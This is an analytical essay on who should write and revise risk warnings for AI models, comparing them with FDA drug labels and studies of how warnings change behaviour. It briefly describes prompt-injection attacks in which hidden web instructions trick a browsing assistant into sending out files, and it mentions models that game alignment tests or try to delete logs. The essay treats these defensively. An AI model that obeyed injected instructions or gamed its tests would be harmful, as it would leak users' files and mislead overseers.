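Suppose a developer tests its model on 1,000 questions about drug interactions and marks 80 answers as wrong. It warns hospitals that the model gets about 8% of such questions wrong. Some hospitals stop using it, and others have pharmacists check every answer. Then the developer finds that 50 of those 80 answers were right and its answer key was out of date. The true error rate is 3%, and the warning is now causing needless work and perhaps keeping a useful tool from patients.

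If the developer needed approval to correct the figure, the process could take longer than the model stays in use. Drug regulators have been slow to withdraw doubtful warnings. The FDA began lifting its restrictions on Avandia six years after the first boxed warnings, and low-dose estrogen creams carried boxed warnings for about two decades. Regulators do sometimes remove warnings, though. *New Serious Safety Warnings for Targeted Anticancer Agents* found that four of 37 cancer drugs ended up with fewer boxed warnings than they started with.

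If the developer had to give notice and reasons, the hospitals would wait two weeks for the warning to change. The developer could shorten even that wait by immediately adding a dated note that it had found errors in the answer key and believed the true rate was 3%. The old figure would stay visible beside the note until the two weeks were over. This would let the developer publish a reassuring claim at once, but readers would see that the claim was new and which figure it was meant to replace.

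The two weeks are useful because the developer might be wrong the second time. Perhaps the old answer key was right about 30 of the 50 questions, which would make the true rate 6%. Pharmacists could catch the mistake if they saw the questions. The developer may not want to publish them, since later models could learn the answers in training, but it could show them to an external reviewer.

Public notice of a change works less well when nobody outside the developer can safely see the evidence. A developer might warn that its model could help a novice make a virus, then come to believe that the test exaggerated the danger. It couldn't publish the details without helping the people it is worried about, so the public would have to take its reasons on trust. In such cases, it makes sense to require approval from someone who can examine the evidence in private, even though a mistaken warning would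 then last longer.

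## What a warning should contain, and whether it changes what people do

Who may write or weaken a warning matters only if people act on it. In 2002, Merck and the FDA finally agreed on a Vioxx label that recommended against long-term use of the high dose. But Graham (2004), in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH*, told senators that the change had "absolutely no effect" on how often doctors prescribed that dose. His testimony alone doesn't establish this, because he gave no prescribing figures and thought the FDA should have banned the high dose.

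Graham also described an FDA meeting in September 2004 at which a senior official asked why he had studied Vioxx and heart attacks, since the agency had already changed the label. Merck withdrew the drug eight days later. If his account is right, the new label reassured officials but didn't change what doctors did.

### How doctors respond to drug warnings

Other warnings have changed prescribing, though often in ways the FDA didn't intend. In 2012 Stacie Dusetzina and colleagues reviewed 49 studies of FDA warnings about 16 drugs or groups of drugs. Some warnings had large, immediate effects, but many had delayed effects or none. When the FDA told doctors to monitor patients more closely, prescribing generally fell, while monitoring rose only modestly and briefly. According to *Many Federal drug risk alerts fail to achieve the recommended changes*, a US government summary of the review, some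 warnings also reduced use among patients who were not at risk.

Suppose a drug is dangerous only for people with weak kidneys, and the FDA asks doctors to test a patient's kidneys before prescribing it. On this evidence, some doctors will stop prescribing the drug to anyone, and most of the others will keep prescribing it with little more testing than before. Some patients with healthy kidneys will then lose a useful treatment, and some with weak kidneys will still get a drug that is dangerous for them.

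Warnings also seem to work better on people who have not yet started using a product. CHEST Physician reports a study of the asthma drug montelukast, which gained a boxed warning about psychiatric effects in 2020. The study followed roughly 600,000 asthma patients each month. Before the warning, doctors started about 5.8 of every 1,000 nonusers on the drug each month. That rate fell by 1.7, or almost 30%, immediately after the warning.

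Overall use did not drop significantly right after the warning. It declined by 0.9 users per 1,000 patients each month, which over a year would take it from about 160 users per 1,000 patients to about 149. Doctors and patients are presumably reluctant to stop a drug that appears to be working. A hospital whose staff already rely on an AI model every day may be just as reluctant to give it up, so a warning is probably most useful before the hospital chooses the model.

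The wording may matter as well. *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing* compares warnings that British regulators issued in 2004 and 2009 about giving antipsychotic drugs to people with dementia. In Scotland, the evidence of an effect was much stronger for the 2004 warning. The two warnings differed in both design and distribution, so it is hard to isolate one cause. But the result fits earlier American research, in which warnings had more effect when they specified what prescribers should do.

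Most of these studies compare prescribing before and after a warning, so an existing trend can look like an effect of the warning. If prescriptions were already falling by 2% a month, the measured drop would include a decline that would have happened anyway. *Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England* notes that studies with stronger designs, which account for existing trends, tend to find smaller or mixed effects.

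### The dispute over antidepressants

In October 2004 the FDA ordered a boxed warning that antidepressants can increase suicidal thoughts and behavior in children and adolescents. It later extended the warning to young adults. Researchers have studied this warning more than any other, and they still disagree about whether it did more harm than good.

An FDA analysis of randomized trials in young people found suicidal thoughts or behavior about twice as often on the drugs as on placebo (relative risk 1.95, 95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.98). *Duty to Warn* (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020) reports that none of the young people in the trials died by suicide, although most of the trials excluded patients who were actively suicidal. The FDA wanted doctors to watch young patients closely, since a doctor who didn't know about the effect might mistake new suicidal thoughts for a sign that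 the drug wasn't working yet and raise the dose.

Critics say the antidepressant warning frightened doctors and families away from treatment. *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) examined insurance claims from 11 health plans covering about 7.5 million people. In the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use among adolescents was down 31% and poisonings with psychiatric drugs were up 21.7%, according to Contemporary Pediatrics' *After drug warning, teen suicide attempts jump*. The researchers used these poisonings as a proxy for suicide attempts. Completed suicides did not change in any age group.

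Spielmans and colleagues reply that this is a poor measure, because it picks up only about 40% of suicide attempts and about a third of the American poisonings it counts were not attempts. They also point out that the share of young people taking antidepressants changed by less than one percentage point. That is compatible with the 31% figure because few adolescents took the drugs. A fall from 2.5% to 1.75%, for example, is a 30% drop but only 0.75 percentage points. Such a small change in treatment seems unlikely to cause a rise of more than a fifth in suicide attempts among all adolescents.

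A broader review, *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (2024), found 34 studies and relied on the 11 that met its design standards. Several of them found less mental health care after the warnings, followed by marked increases in drug poisonings and suicide deaths. The only study that measured whether doctors monitored patients more closely found no evidence that they did.

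In a spring 2026 article published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, Khan, Arora and Prasad went further and called on the FDA to remove the boxed warning. One argument for removal is that youth suicide had been declining before the warnings. Psychiatric News' *Youth Suicides Increased After FDA Required Antidepressant Warnings* reports that the rate among people aged 10 to 19 fell from 6.4 per 100,000 in 1990 to 4.2 in 2002.

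Three scientists, two of whom had worked on an analysis of adult trials behind the warning, answered in Cato's magazine, Regulation. Their best argument is that the timing of changes in suicide rates doesn't match the drop in prescribing. From early 2005 to the end of 2007, antidepressant prescribing to young people fell by 20%, but suicide rates also fell, by 30% among girls aged 15 to 19 and by 13% among boys of that age. Prescribing was back at its 2004 level by 2011 and kept growing, while the steep rise in girls' suicide rates began only in 2013 or 2014. They also doubt that the label caused the drop in prescribing, because news coverage came first and drug companies cut their spending on promotion by about 35% between 2004 and 2006.

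They add that European labels are stricter than American ones, yet suicide among European teenagers fell. In a second Cato Institute article, Khan and colleagues respond that young Europeans went on taking antidepressants, and that use rose by between 23% and 52% in studies covering the pandemic. If so, neither side can learn much from Europe about what happens when treatment declines, because doctors there didn't follow the stricter labels.

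The claim that the warning caused a wave of suicides looks weak, mainly because suicides fell while prescribing was falling. The evidence that young people got less treatment is better, though the publicity may have contributed as much as the label. The warning described a real danger and probably changed what many doctors did, but it apparently didn't get them to watch their patients more closely. That last finding comes from one study, but it matches Dusetzina's review.

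A warning can also do harm when the danger turns out to be smaller than feared. The FDA warned that varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, might cause serious psychiatric problems. Use of the drug fell by 38% in Medicaid, the US health program for people on low incomes, according to *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use*. The FDA removed the boxed warning in 2016, after a trial with about 8,000 smokers. Some people who avoided the drug in the meantime probably kept smoking, which was much more dangerous.

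### What notices do to people who use AI

Doctors have the training and time to look up a drug, but most people who see a notice about AI are busy with something else. The notice also usually has the same wording whether the answer above it is right or wrong.

A more specific signal can help. In a 2024 experiment, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI began its answer with words such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. The impersonal version, "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. Accuracy seemed to improve because people relied less on the AI's wrong answers, although they still accepted some.

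A phrase like this is useful only if the model expresses uncertainty more often when it is wrong. A model that hedged every answer would help users no more than a fixed line at the bottom of the screen. In practice, models have moved toward not hedging at all. Sonali Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025 that the share of answers to medical questions that included a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to just under 1% for 2025 models.

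This decline is partly justified, since later models make fewer mistakes and people soon learn to skip a sentence they see every time. But a model that adds a disclaimer to one answer in a hundred probably omits it from many wrong answers.

Most of the notices that legislators require on companion chatbots tell users only that they are talking to an AI. Two large experiments on social media posts suggest that such notices do little. *Labeling AI-generated media online* tested labels on misleading AI-generated images and found that warnings generally made people less likely to believe the images and less willing to share them. Labels that disclosed only that AI had made an image did not necessarily change whether people engaged with it. A chatbot conversation is very different from a social media post, so the result is only suggestive.

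Reminding someone in distress that a chatbot isn't human might even be harmful. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and communication, argued in 2026 that people who confide in a chatbot usually already know this. Telling a lonely person so at a bad moment could make them feel more alone. This is an argument, not an experimental result, and one could reasonably argue the opposite, since a reminder might prompt some users to call a friend. A trial could give the reminder to randomly chosen users and measure how lonely they felt a week later and whether they had contacted anyone. Asking whether they had noticed the reminder would not show whether it helped or harmed them.

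Labels can also make people trust a product more. *From assistance to autonomy* describes research presented at an FDA event in January 2026 on AI tools for heart patients. Information about regulatory approval, performance, oversight by doctors and the benefits of AI raised patients' trust by 14% to 19% and their willingness to use the tools by 13% to 18%. More trust is good only if the tools deserve it, so a better measure of a label is whether people rely on the tool for tasks it does well and check it on tasks it does badly.

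### A one-page card

People may also ignore a document because it is too long. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) designed a one-page description of an AI system's purpose, benefits, risks and safeguards, and compared it with a full report containing the same kinds of information. Their 235 participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public who roughly matched the US population in age, sex and race.

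Each participant read the card for one imaginary system and the report for another. One system let supermarket customers pay by showing their face, and the other read license plates in the car park. After reading each document, the participant wrote an email of 50 to 250 words supporting or opposing the system. Two of the researchers then scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

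| | Email score with the report | Email score with the card | Time with the report | Time with the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

The experts gained slightly more from the card than the public did, so a short text can help more than just the people who find the long one difficult. Still, emails scored higher if they covered things like risks, safeguards and benefits, which the card sets out under headings, so someone could score well by copying points from the card without thinking much about them. The experiment also didn't test whether people used either system more safely.

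A short text also makes omissions harder to notice. One developer in the study thought "there may be something missing in the big picture". When the same company writes the card and the report, it can leave an awkward result off the card, much as Anthropic left Mythos 5's web browsing figures out of its summary. So the card needs a link to the full evidence, and someone other than its author has to compare the two.

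### The cost of one more warning

Listing every risk in a warning avoids omissions but can lead people to ignore it. In 2011 Jon Duke and colleagues counted the side effects on more than 5,000 American drug labels and found an average of about 70 each, with more than 500 on one label. Doctors also see frequent safety alerts when they prescribe drugs by computer, and a 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that they overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Many of those alerts were probably irrelevant to the patient, but a habit of clicking past them makes it easier to miss a relevant one.

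Adding warnings about minor problems can draw attention away from the important ones. Suppose a nurse spends one minute reading the warnings for an AI model. If there are five important warnings, each gets 12 seconds. If the developer adds 15 about minor problems, each of the 20 gets three seconds, so the important five get 15 seconds in total instead of 60. Real readers don't divide their time so evenly, and a good layout reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

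The developer's lawyers might still prefer the list of 20. If one of the minor problems injures somebody, they can point to the sentence about it. If the nurse misses a serious warning because of the clutter, nobody is likely to blame the extra warnings. So a company will write too many warnings if it fears only lawsuits, and too few if it fears only lost sales. Courts can partly correct for excess warnings after an injury, because the injured person can argue that the company buried the warning that mattered.

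Regulators have tried to limit the length of the most important warnings. An FDA rule required the boxed warning on the antidepressant Wellbutrin to become more concise in 2013, and an article in Regulation (2026) shows three versions of it. An AI developer could check whether each sentence in a notice would change what a reader does. "AI can make mistakes" would often fail this test. "This model often confuses doses for adults and children, so check the dose with a pharmacist" would pass, if tests supported it. Findings that fail can stay in the system card, where researchers may need them.

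### Two proposed labels for medical AI

Researchers in medicine have already proposed labels for AI modeled on those for drugs and food. In 2024 Elaine Nsoesie of Boston University and Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT suggested a "responsible use" label based on the FDA's drug labels. *Using labels to limit AI misuse in health* (Eva, 2024) lists the label's eight parts. *“Nutrition Facts Labels” for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices* (Gerke, 2023), published in the *George Washington Law Review*, proposes eleven items and a design like the nutrition panel on food packaging.

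| What the reader wants to know | Nsoesie and Ghassemi | Gerke |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is this? | No separate part | Model identifiers; model type; model characteristics |
| What is it for? | Approved usage | Indications for use |
| What is it not for? | Unapproved usage | Listed under warnings |
| What can go wrong? | Potential side effects; warnings and precautions; adverse reactions | Model limitations, warnings and precautions |
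| Does it work for people like me? | Use in specific populations | Covered by the data and performance items |
| What is the evidence? | Completed studies; ingredients | Validation and model performance; details on the data sets |
| What must I do first? | No separate part | Preparation before use and application |
| What could I use instead? | No separate part | Alternative choices |
| Anything else? | No separate part | Privacy and security; additional information |

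Nsoesie and Ghassemi give unapproved uses a separate section, which seems right for models that can do many things. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Ghassemi describes a model that suggests billing codes from a patient's notes. Its developer may have tested it for this use and found that it overbills for certain conditions. A hospital could also use the model to decide who should see a specialist, but the hospital would have no evidence that the model does this well.

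One hospital had a model that predicted which patients would die during their stay, and wanted to use it to start conversations about their care earlier. During planning, somebody asked whether it could also help decide who went to intensive care. But some patients may have a low predicted risk of death because patients like them have usually received intensive treatment. Withholding that treatment based on the prediction could kill them. A general notice that the model makes mistakes would not have warned staff of this danger, because the prediction might have been accurate.

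Gerke's most unusual item is the list of alternatives. People can act on a warning more easily if they know their alternatives, as women deciding about Depo-Provera needed to know about other contraceptives. Gerke acknowledges that developers will not want to advertise their competitors, and suggests a link to the FDA's website as a compromise. For a chatbot, the best alternative is often a person, such as a pharmacist, so the developer wouldn't have to name a competitor.

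Both labels suit a tool with one main purpose better than a chatbot that people ask about anything. A label covering every possible use would be far too long. A developer could instead write labels for uses that are both common and dangerous, such as questions about drugs, and show the relevant part when someone asks.

The American Medical Informatics Association's *DCI AI Policy Brief* suggests that clinicians and patients may need separate labels. *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* reports that 33 of 42 patients thought labels were necessary for AI tools used in their care, but some worried that labels would confuse people or oversimplify.

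### One finding written for three readers

Separate texts for different readers need not contradict each other if they come from one record. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a public tool that produces such texts for test results. It shows researchers a list of the settings missing from a result, while policymakers see a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The team has not yet systematically tested how well readers can use the tool.

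The tool also shows how poor the underlying records are. Of roughly 50,000 results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. In 180 cases where both a developer and an outsider had tested the same model on the same benchmark, the developers reported none of these settings.

Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 reports that, with the safeguards in use at release, 6.5% of web browsing attacks using hidden instructions succeeded. Suppose a company with access to the model builds a browsing assistant for its staff. The regulator, the company and its employees might receive the following versions of this result.

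| | Regulator | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the risk | 6.5% of test attacks succeeded, compared with 2.0% for Mythos Preview and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. We attach the number of attacks and the results for each type. | About 1 in 15 test attacks succeeded, 13 times the rate for Opus 4.8. | Web pages can hide instructions that trick this assistant into sending out your files. In tests, about 1 in 15 of these tricks worked. |
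| Conditions | The model was browsing the web with the safeguards in use at release. Newer safeguards stopped every attack in the test but are not yet in use. | The danger is greatest if the assistant can open private files or send messages while it browses. | This can happen on any page the assistant reads, even if you see nothing odd. |
| What to do | We will tell you when the newer safeguards start, and then repeat the test with new attacks. | Block access to private files during browsing, or make a person approve every message and upload. | Before you approve a message or upload, check what is in it and where it is going. |

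The regulator needs the most detail because its job is to judge the developer's claims. For instance, the value of a claim like "stopped every attack" depends on how many attacks were tried. If none of 300 attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%. (With no successes, a common rule of thumb for the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is three divided by the number of attempts.) Real attackers will also adapt to the new safeguards, so the developer promises to repeat the test with new attacks.

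The deployer can do the most to reduce the danger. If it blocks the assistant's access to private files during browsing, an attack can't send those files anywhere, and the deployer can shorten or drop the notice to users. A deployer that only passes the warning on leaves employees to catch each attack themselves, when they are busy and the assistant has usually been right. The deployer should first make the product as safe as it reasonably can, then warn users only about the danger that remains.

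The number given to users is the easiest to misread. It means that 1 in 15 attacks succeeded. Most web pages contain no attack, so the chance that an ordinary page causes harm is far lower. Bogucka and colleagues cite research showing that people who struggle with numbers understand "3 out of 10" better than "30%", but a clear fraction can still frighten people who mistake what it measures. If users think the figure means that one page in 15 is dangerous, it would be better to leave it out and keep the instruction.

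The company can test whether the notice works. Gerke suggests that the FDA could require makers of medical AI to show that the intended users understand a product's benefits, risks and limits from the label alone, and says the agency asked for similar evidence about Apple's app for recording heart rhythms. For the browsing assistant, the company would also need to test whether the notice changes what people do. It could show the notice to half of a group of employees, have the assistant ask all of them to approve a suspicious upload, and count how many in each half refuse. It should also include some harmless uploads, because a notice that makes people refuse every upload only discourages them from using the assistant.

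## The case for and against each possible decider

Every version of the browsing warning depends on the developer having measured the 6.5% figure properly and described it fairly. A regulator, an independent reviewer, a court or a deployer could check that work or take over part of the decision. Each of these has supporters, and some people would leave the decision with the developer.

### The developer

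The case for the developer runs roughly as follows.

1. The developer knows more about its model's dangers than anyone else.
2. It can change a warning within hours of learning something new.
3. It can't safely publish all its evidence, so outsiders would write with less information.
4. A developer that misleads its customers will lose them, so it has good reason to be accurate.
5. Therefore, the developer should decide what its warnings contain.

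Premise 1 is a common reply to worries about industry influence, according to AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). Premise 3 comes closest to a developer's own case against outside control. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's safety information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Withholding the first kind protects the public, while withholding the second protects Anthropic, so a developer that withholds information should state which reason applies. Anthropic is nonetheless giving a team from METR "employee-like" access to its internal information.

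Premise 4 is the most doubtful, because customers can't punish a developer for something they can't see. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which Anthropic let METR read. There, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

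This case is mild because the public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate. But the sentence left out the company's doubt, and no customer could have noticed the omission. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks were low, but says it is plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

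Anthropic itself gave METR the private version, so its control over the text didn't stop anyone from finding the difference. But METR's review appeared in November, and other developers may be less open. Premises 1 and 2 are good reasons to let the developer write the first draft and add a warning immediately, but much weaker reasons to give it the final decision on a reassuring claim, where its commercial interest is strongest.

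### A government regulator

Emilia Javorsky, a physician and scientist at the AI-risk nonprofit Future of Life Institute, wants an agency to test frontier models before release. *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* is about release rather than the wording of warnings, but Javorsky's argument extends naturally to warnings.

1. A company that needs nobody's permission has little reason to pay for tests that might hurt its sales.
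2. An agency that can keep a product off the market can make the company run those tests and show that the product is safe.
3. The agency earns nothing from the product's sales.
4. Therefore, the agency should have the final say over release, and over the warnings that go with it.

One example in favor of letting a regulator decide is thalidomide, a sleeping pill that European doctors also gave for morning sickness. In 1960 the American application reached Frances Kelsey, who was in her first month as an FDA reviewer. She rejected it because the company had not provided adequate evidence of safety. The company visited her dozens of times, and even colleagues criticized her. Reports of severe birth defects began to arrive from Europe in 1961, and the drug eventually harmed at least 10,000 children. Kelsey could withstand the pressure partly because the company needed her consent.

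The AI Now Institute supports premise 1 by citing the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who observed that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Her observation also weakens the developer's claim to know the most about its model's risks. A developer that has never tested its model on children's drug doses may know no more about that danger than a pediatrician who has used the model for a week.

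Some developers have asked for a regulator. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, recommended to a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that the government create an agency to license the most capable models and require independent audits.

Opponents mostly object to the consequences of premise 2. In the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson warned early in the debate that licensing would lead to technological stagnation. A later reply, *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, argues that delaying a frontier model could do more harm than delaying a treatment for a disease, because the model could speed up work across the whole economy. It adds that large companies can afford lawyers and withstand long waits, while startups and university labs can't.

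Javorsky concedes part of this. The number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell roughly eightyfold between 1950 and 2010. Regulation is only one possible cause, and another is that companies tend to find the easy drugs first. But she thinks officials have become too cautious because they take the blame for a bad approval.

These objections are about delaying a release, and an agency could in principle review the wording without delaying anything. But the FDA's power over wording comes largely from its power over sales, which is why Merck could hold out so long over Vioxx once the drug was on the market. The AI Now Institute likewise finds that the FDA's power drops significantly once a product is on sale. An AI regulator that couldn't delay a release would need some other penalty that works quickly, such as the right to attach its own statement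 to the system card.

A regulator could also require something less than full approval. NTIA's *Food and Drug Regulation* (2024) points to the FDA's rules for medical devices, which vary with risk. Most devices in the lowest class need no review before sale, most in the middle class need only a notification that the FDA reviews, and most in the highest class need approval. NTIA thought notification could suit AI systems of limited risk, but warned that even this might slow or discourage development.

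In July 2026, the Cato Institute argued that the White House had used an executive order to create something like an FDA for AI. Claude Fable had been unavailable for weeks over safety concerns, and OpenAI had delayed GPT-5.6, reportedly at the government's request. Cato's main complaint was that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. This is a strong objection to vetting without published standards, but it applies less clearly to the FDA's approach, since the FDA has written tests for each part of a label and publishes its reviews of new drugs.

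A new American agency would also have to defend its decisions in court. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. A developer could therefore ask a judge to decide afresh whether, for example, a routine update counts as a new model. The AI Now Institute advises Congress to explicitly give any new agency the power to settle such questions.

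### How far the drug comparison holds

Two papers from 2024 question whether anyone should copy the FDA directly. In one, *An FDA for AI?*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, both at Harvard, examine "approval regulation", in which a company must run experiments before the government licenses its product. They conclude that it would suit frontier models badly if "simplistically applied", because the product is hard to define, the harms are too uncertain for anyone to attach probabilities to them, and the risks may be transmissible.

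The other paper, from the AI Now Institute, came out of discussions with a group of experts. When asked whether AI needs an FDA, many of them answered "No, at least not in that exact form". The institute takes no position on whether to create a new agency. It finds that FDA-style checks work best for finished applications, such as a tool for reading X-rays, and much less well for the general model underneath.

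Some of the differences between drugs and AI models only call for a different design, while others are more serious.

The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions, but nobody can list every use of a general model. A label therefore can't cover all of a model's uses, though it can cover the most common dangerous ones. Doctors also prescribe drugs for conditions that aren't on the label. The FDA already has a process for ingredients that go into many drugs. A supplier can file confidential details about an ingredient in a "drug master file", which reviewers consult when a company applies to sell a drug containing it. AI Now Institute suggests that these files may be a useful example for general models. A developer could file its evidence once, and a regulator could use it to review each medical product built on the model.

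Unlike a drug, whose composition is fixed, a model keeps changing. GPT-6.2 followed GPT-6 Astra after about eleven weeks. At that pace, if an agency took ten months to review a model, three successors would be out and a fourth about to appear by the time it finished. The drug timetable therefore can't work for AI, but a faster one might, particularly if reviewers only had to examine what had changed since the previous version.

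Before a drug trial, the company and the FDA agree on an end point, the outcome that will determine whether the drug worked. People could also set a standard in advance for some AI risks. For example, pharmacists could agree on the right answers to 1,000 questions about doses and on the error rate that would require a warning.

There are no settled methods for measuring the risk that people lose control of an AI system. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that it is hard to tell whether a good score on an alignment test means that a model is well behaved or that its training taught it to game the test. For this risk, the comparison with drug regulation fails for now, because a regulator asked to approve a warning that calls the risk "low" would have no agreed measurement to check it against. That may change. AI Now points out that people also argued for decades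 about what should count as evidence for a drug.

**A prescriber.** A doctor can refuse to prescribe a drug, and an insurer can refuse to pay for it. AI Now calls them a second line of defense when the regulator has been too lenient. Someone using a chatbot at home has neither, so protection has to come more from what the product does, such as referring a question about a child's dose to a pharmacist, and less from the warning text.

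A more serious difference is that the people an AI model harms may never see the warning. Drug warnings are written on the assumption that the reader will take the drug or is caring for someone who will. But an employer might use a model to sort 10,000 job applications, and the system card might report that the model marks down people with gaps in their work history. The employer can read the card but may not mind losing some good applicants, and the applicants will never see it. The AI Now Institute distinguishes the "users" of AI, who buy and run it, from the "subjects" it is used on, who often have less power and can't opt out.

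Drugs can also harm people who never read the label, as thalidomide harmed unborn children, but the mothers who took it had every reason to heed a warning. An employer who uses a model to screen applicants may have interests opposed to theirs, and someone planning an attack wants to cause harm. Warnings are a poor remedy for such harms, whoever writes them. Telling applicants that a model screened them would help only if they could also ask for a person to look again. Potential victims of an attack need the developer to restrict the model. The FDA's decisions about which drugs may be sold are a more useful comparison here than its drug labels.

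A risk warning for an AI model can include details that help an attacker. A full account of how testers got a model to help with a virus could be dangerous, whereas a drug label's warning about liver failure is of little use to a poisoner. Drug labels have had a smaller version of this problem. OxyContin's instruction not to crush the tablets, for example, could also suggest a way to misuse them.

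This difference changes how the system should be designed, but the comparison still holds. The FDA requires a public label while keeping trade secrets confidential, and an AI regulator could treat dangerous evidence the same way. The public warning would describe the danger in general terms, and someone with access to the evidence would confirm that the description was fair. Secrecy is therefore a reason to involve someone outside the company, because the public can't check the developer's warning for itself.

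### An independent reviewer

Supporters of independent review have mostly argued in 2026 for "embedded" reviewers, who work inside the developer with access like an employee's.

1. A reviewer with this kind of access can see most of what the developer knows.
2. The reviewer has expertise but no product to sell.
3. The reviewer can tell the public where it disagrees with the developer.
4. Therefore, the public should rely on the reviewer's judgment about whether a warning is fair.

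Premise 1 has become more plausible this year. For its report on risks at several companies, METR got access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to their unedited reasoning. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September, recommends that reviewers work continuously, publish detailed reports at least quarterly and have clear ways to escalate problems. Reviewers who reported quarterly would just about keep up with OpenAI's autumn releases.

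Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, raises a different objection to the conclusion. She doesn't want the public to rely on a reviewer's judgment more than it has to. If a reviewer investigates a company and reports only that the risk is low, outsiders can't tell whether the investigation was good. She wants reviewers to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Competing developers could also use the published evidence to copy safety methods that work. They rarely learn about these methods in private, because sharing details with a rival is legally and socially awkward.

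METR, which describes its mission as informing the public, has also published a proposal for telling the public more about the danger that people lose control of frontier AI. Judging by Cotra's essay, METR's aim is more ambitious than approving a company's text. Cotra thinks that developers' safety claims are mostly too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. A reviewer who only checked those claims would miss whatever the developer had chosen not to discuss. She wants reviewers to form their own hypotheses about what could go wrong and look for evidence.

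In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research, which also tests models for developers, instead wants reviewers to verify or falsify the developer's claims and publish the results. Nobody can falsify "the risk is very low", but a reviewer could test "our monitor catches 95% of attempts to delete its logs". Apollo's approach would be most useful for warnings if it pushed developers to make more testable claims. Cotra's seems better at finding dangers that the developer has left out, as GlaxoSmithKline left some of its safety data on Avandia out of its reports to the FDA.

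Cotra acknowledges that full publication has limits. METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face included an appendix on methods but not the prompts or code. When a reviewer withholds evidence that attackers could use, the public still has to trust the reviewer's judgment.

A reviewer also can't order anyone to change a warning. It can embarrass the developer, which may be enough if the developer cares about its reputation for safety. Apollo warns that embedded reviews may achieve little if reviewers lack access or resources, or if decision-makers give their findings little weight.

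### The courts

The majority in Wyeth v. Levine, the case of a musician who lost her forearm, gave the best-known argument for letting courts judge a warning, and that argument can also be applied to AI.

1. A court can make a company hand over internal documents that no reviewer or regulator has seen.
2. The prospect of paying damages gives the company a reason to warn people before they are hurt.
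3. An injured person can sue without waiting for an agency to act.
4. Therefore, courts should have the last word on whether a warning was adequate.

Premise 1 is very strong, as the Vioxx e-mails showed, but Premise 2 is weak for AI. The AI Now Institute considers liability and causation significant barriers. Suppose a clinic's chatbot recommends a fatal dose. The clinic bought it from a software firm, which had adapted a developer's model and connected it to another company's drug database. Each of the four can blame the others, and the model may have changed since the patient used it. A developer that expects to win such cases has less reason to improve its warnings.

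Section 230, a 1996 law, protects online services from liability for what other people post on them. It may not cover chatbots. According to the AI Now Institute, some legal scholars think ChatGPT falls outside the law because it creates content instead of passing on someone else's.

Supporters of lawsuits can reply that better records would reduce these problems. If the law required every company in the chain to document what it supplied and changed, the patient's family could find out where the error arose. The FDA's system works partly this way, because people who sue can later obtain the documents a company has to prepare for approval.

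Even with good records, a court acts after someone has been hurt, and the threat of damages means little for a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) suggests a way to price such dangers in advance. The federal government has long required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and it could do the same for the most severe AI risks. A high price would serve as a warning from people with money at stake, though insurers would be guessing about events that have never happened.

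### Deployers and users

AI Now's finding that drug-style checks fit best on finished applications also supports giving deployers a larger part.

1. How dangerous a model is depends on where people use it.
2. The deployer knows the setting and can test the model there.
3. The deployer can change the product as well as the warning.
4. Therefore, the deployer should decide what its own users are told.

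A hospital knows how it will use a model, including whether a pharmacist will see the model's answer before the patient does. But it doesn't know what the developer found in testing, and it would need a very large trial to discover a rare error itself. If the model makes a dangerous mistake once in 5,000 answers, the hospital would have to check about 15,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

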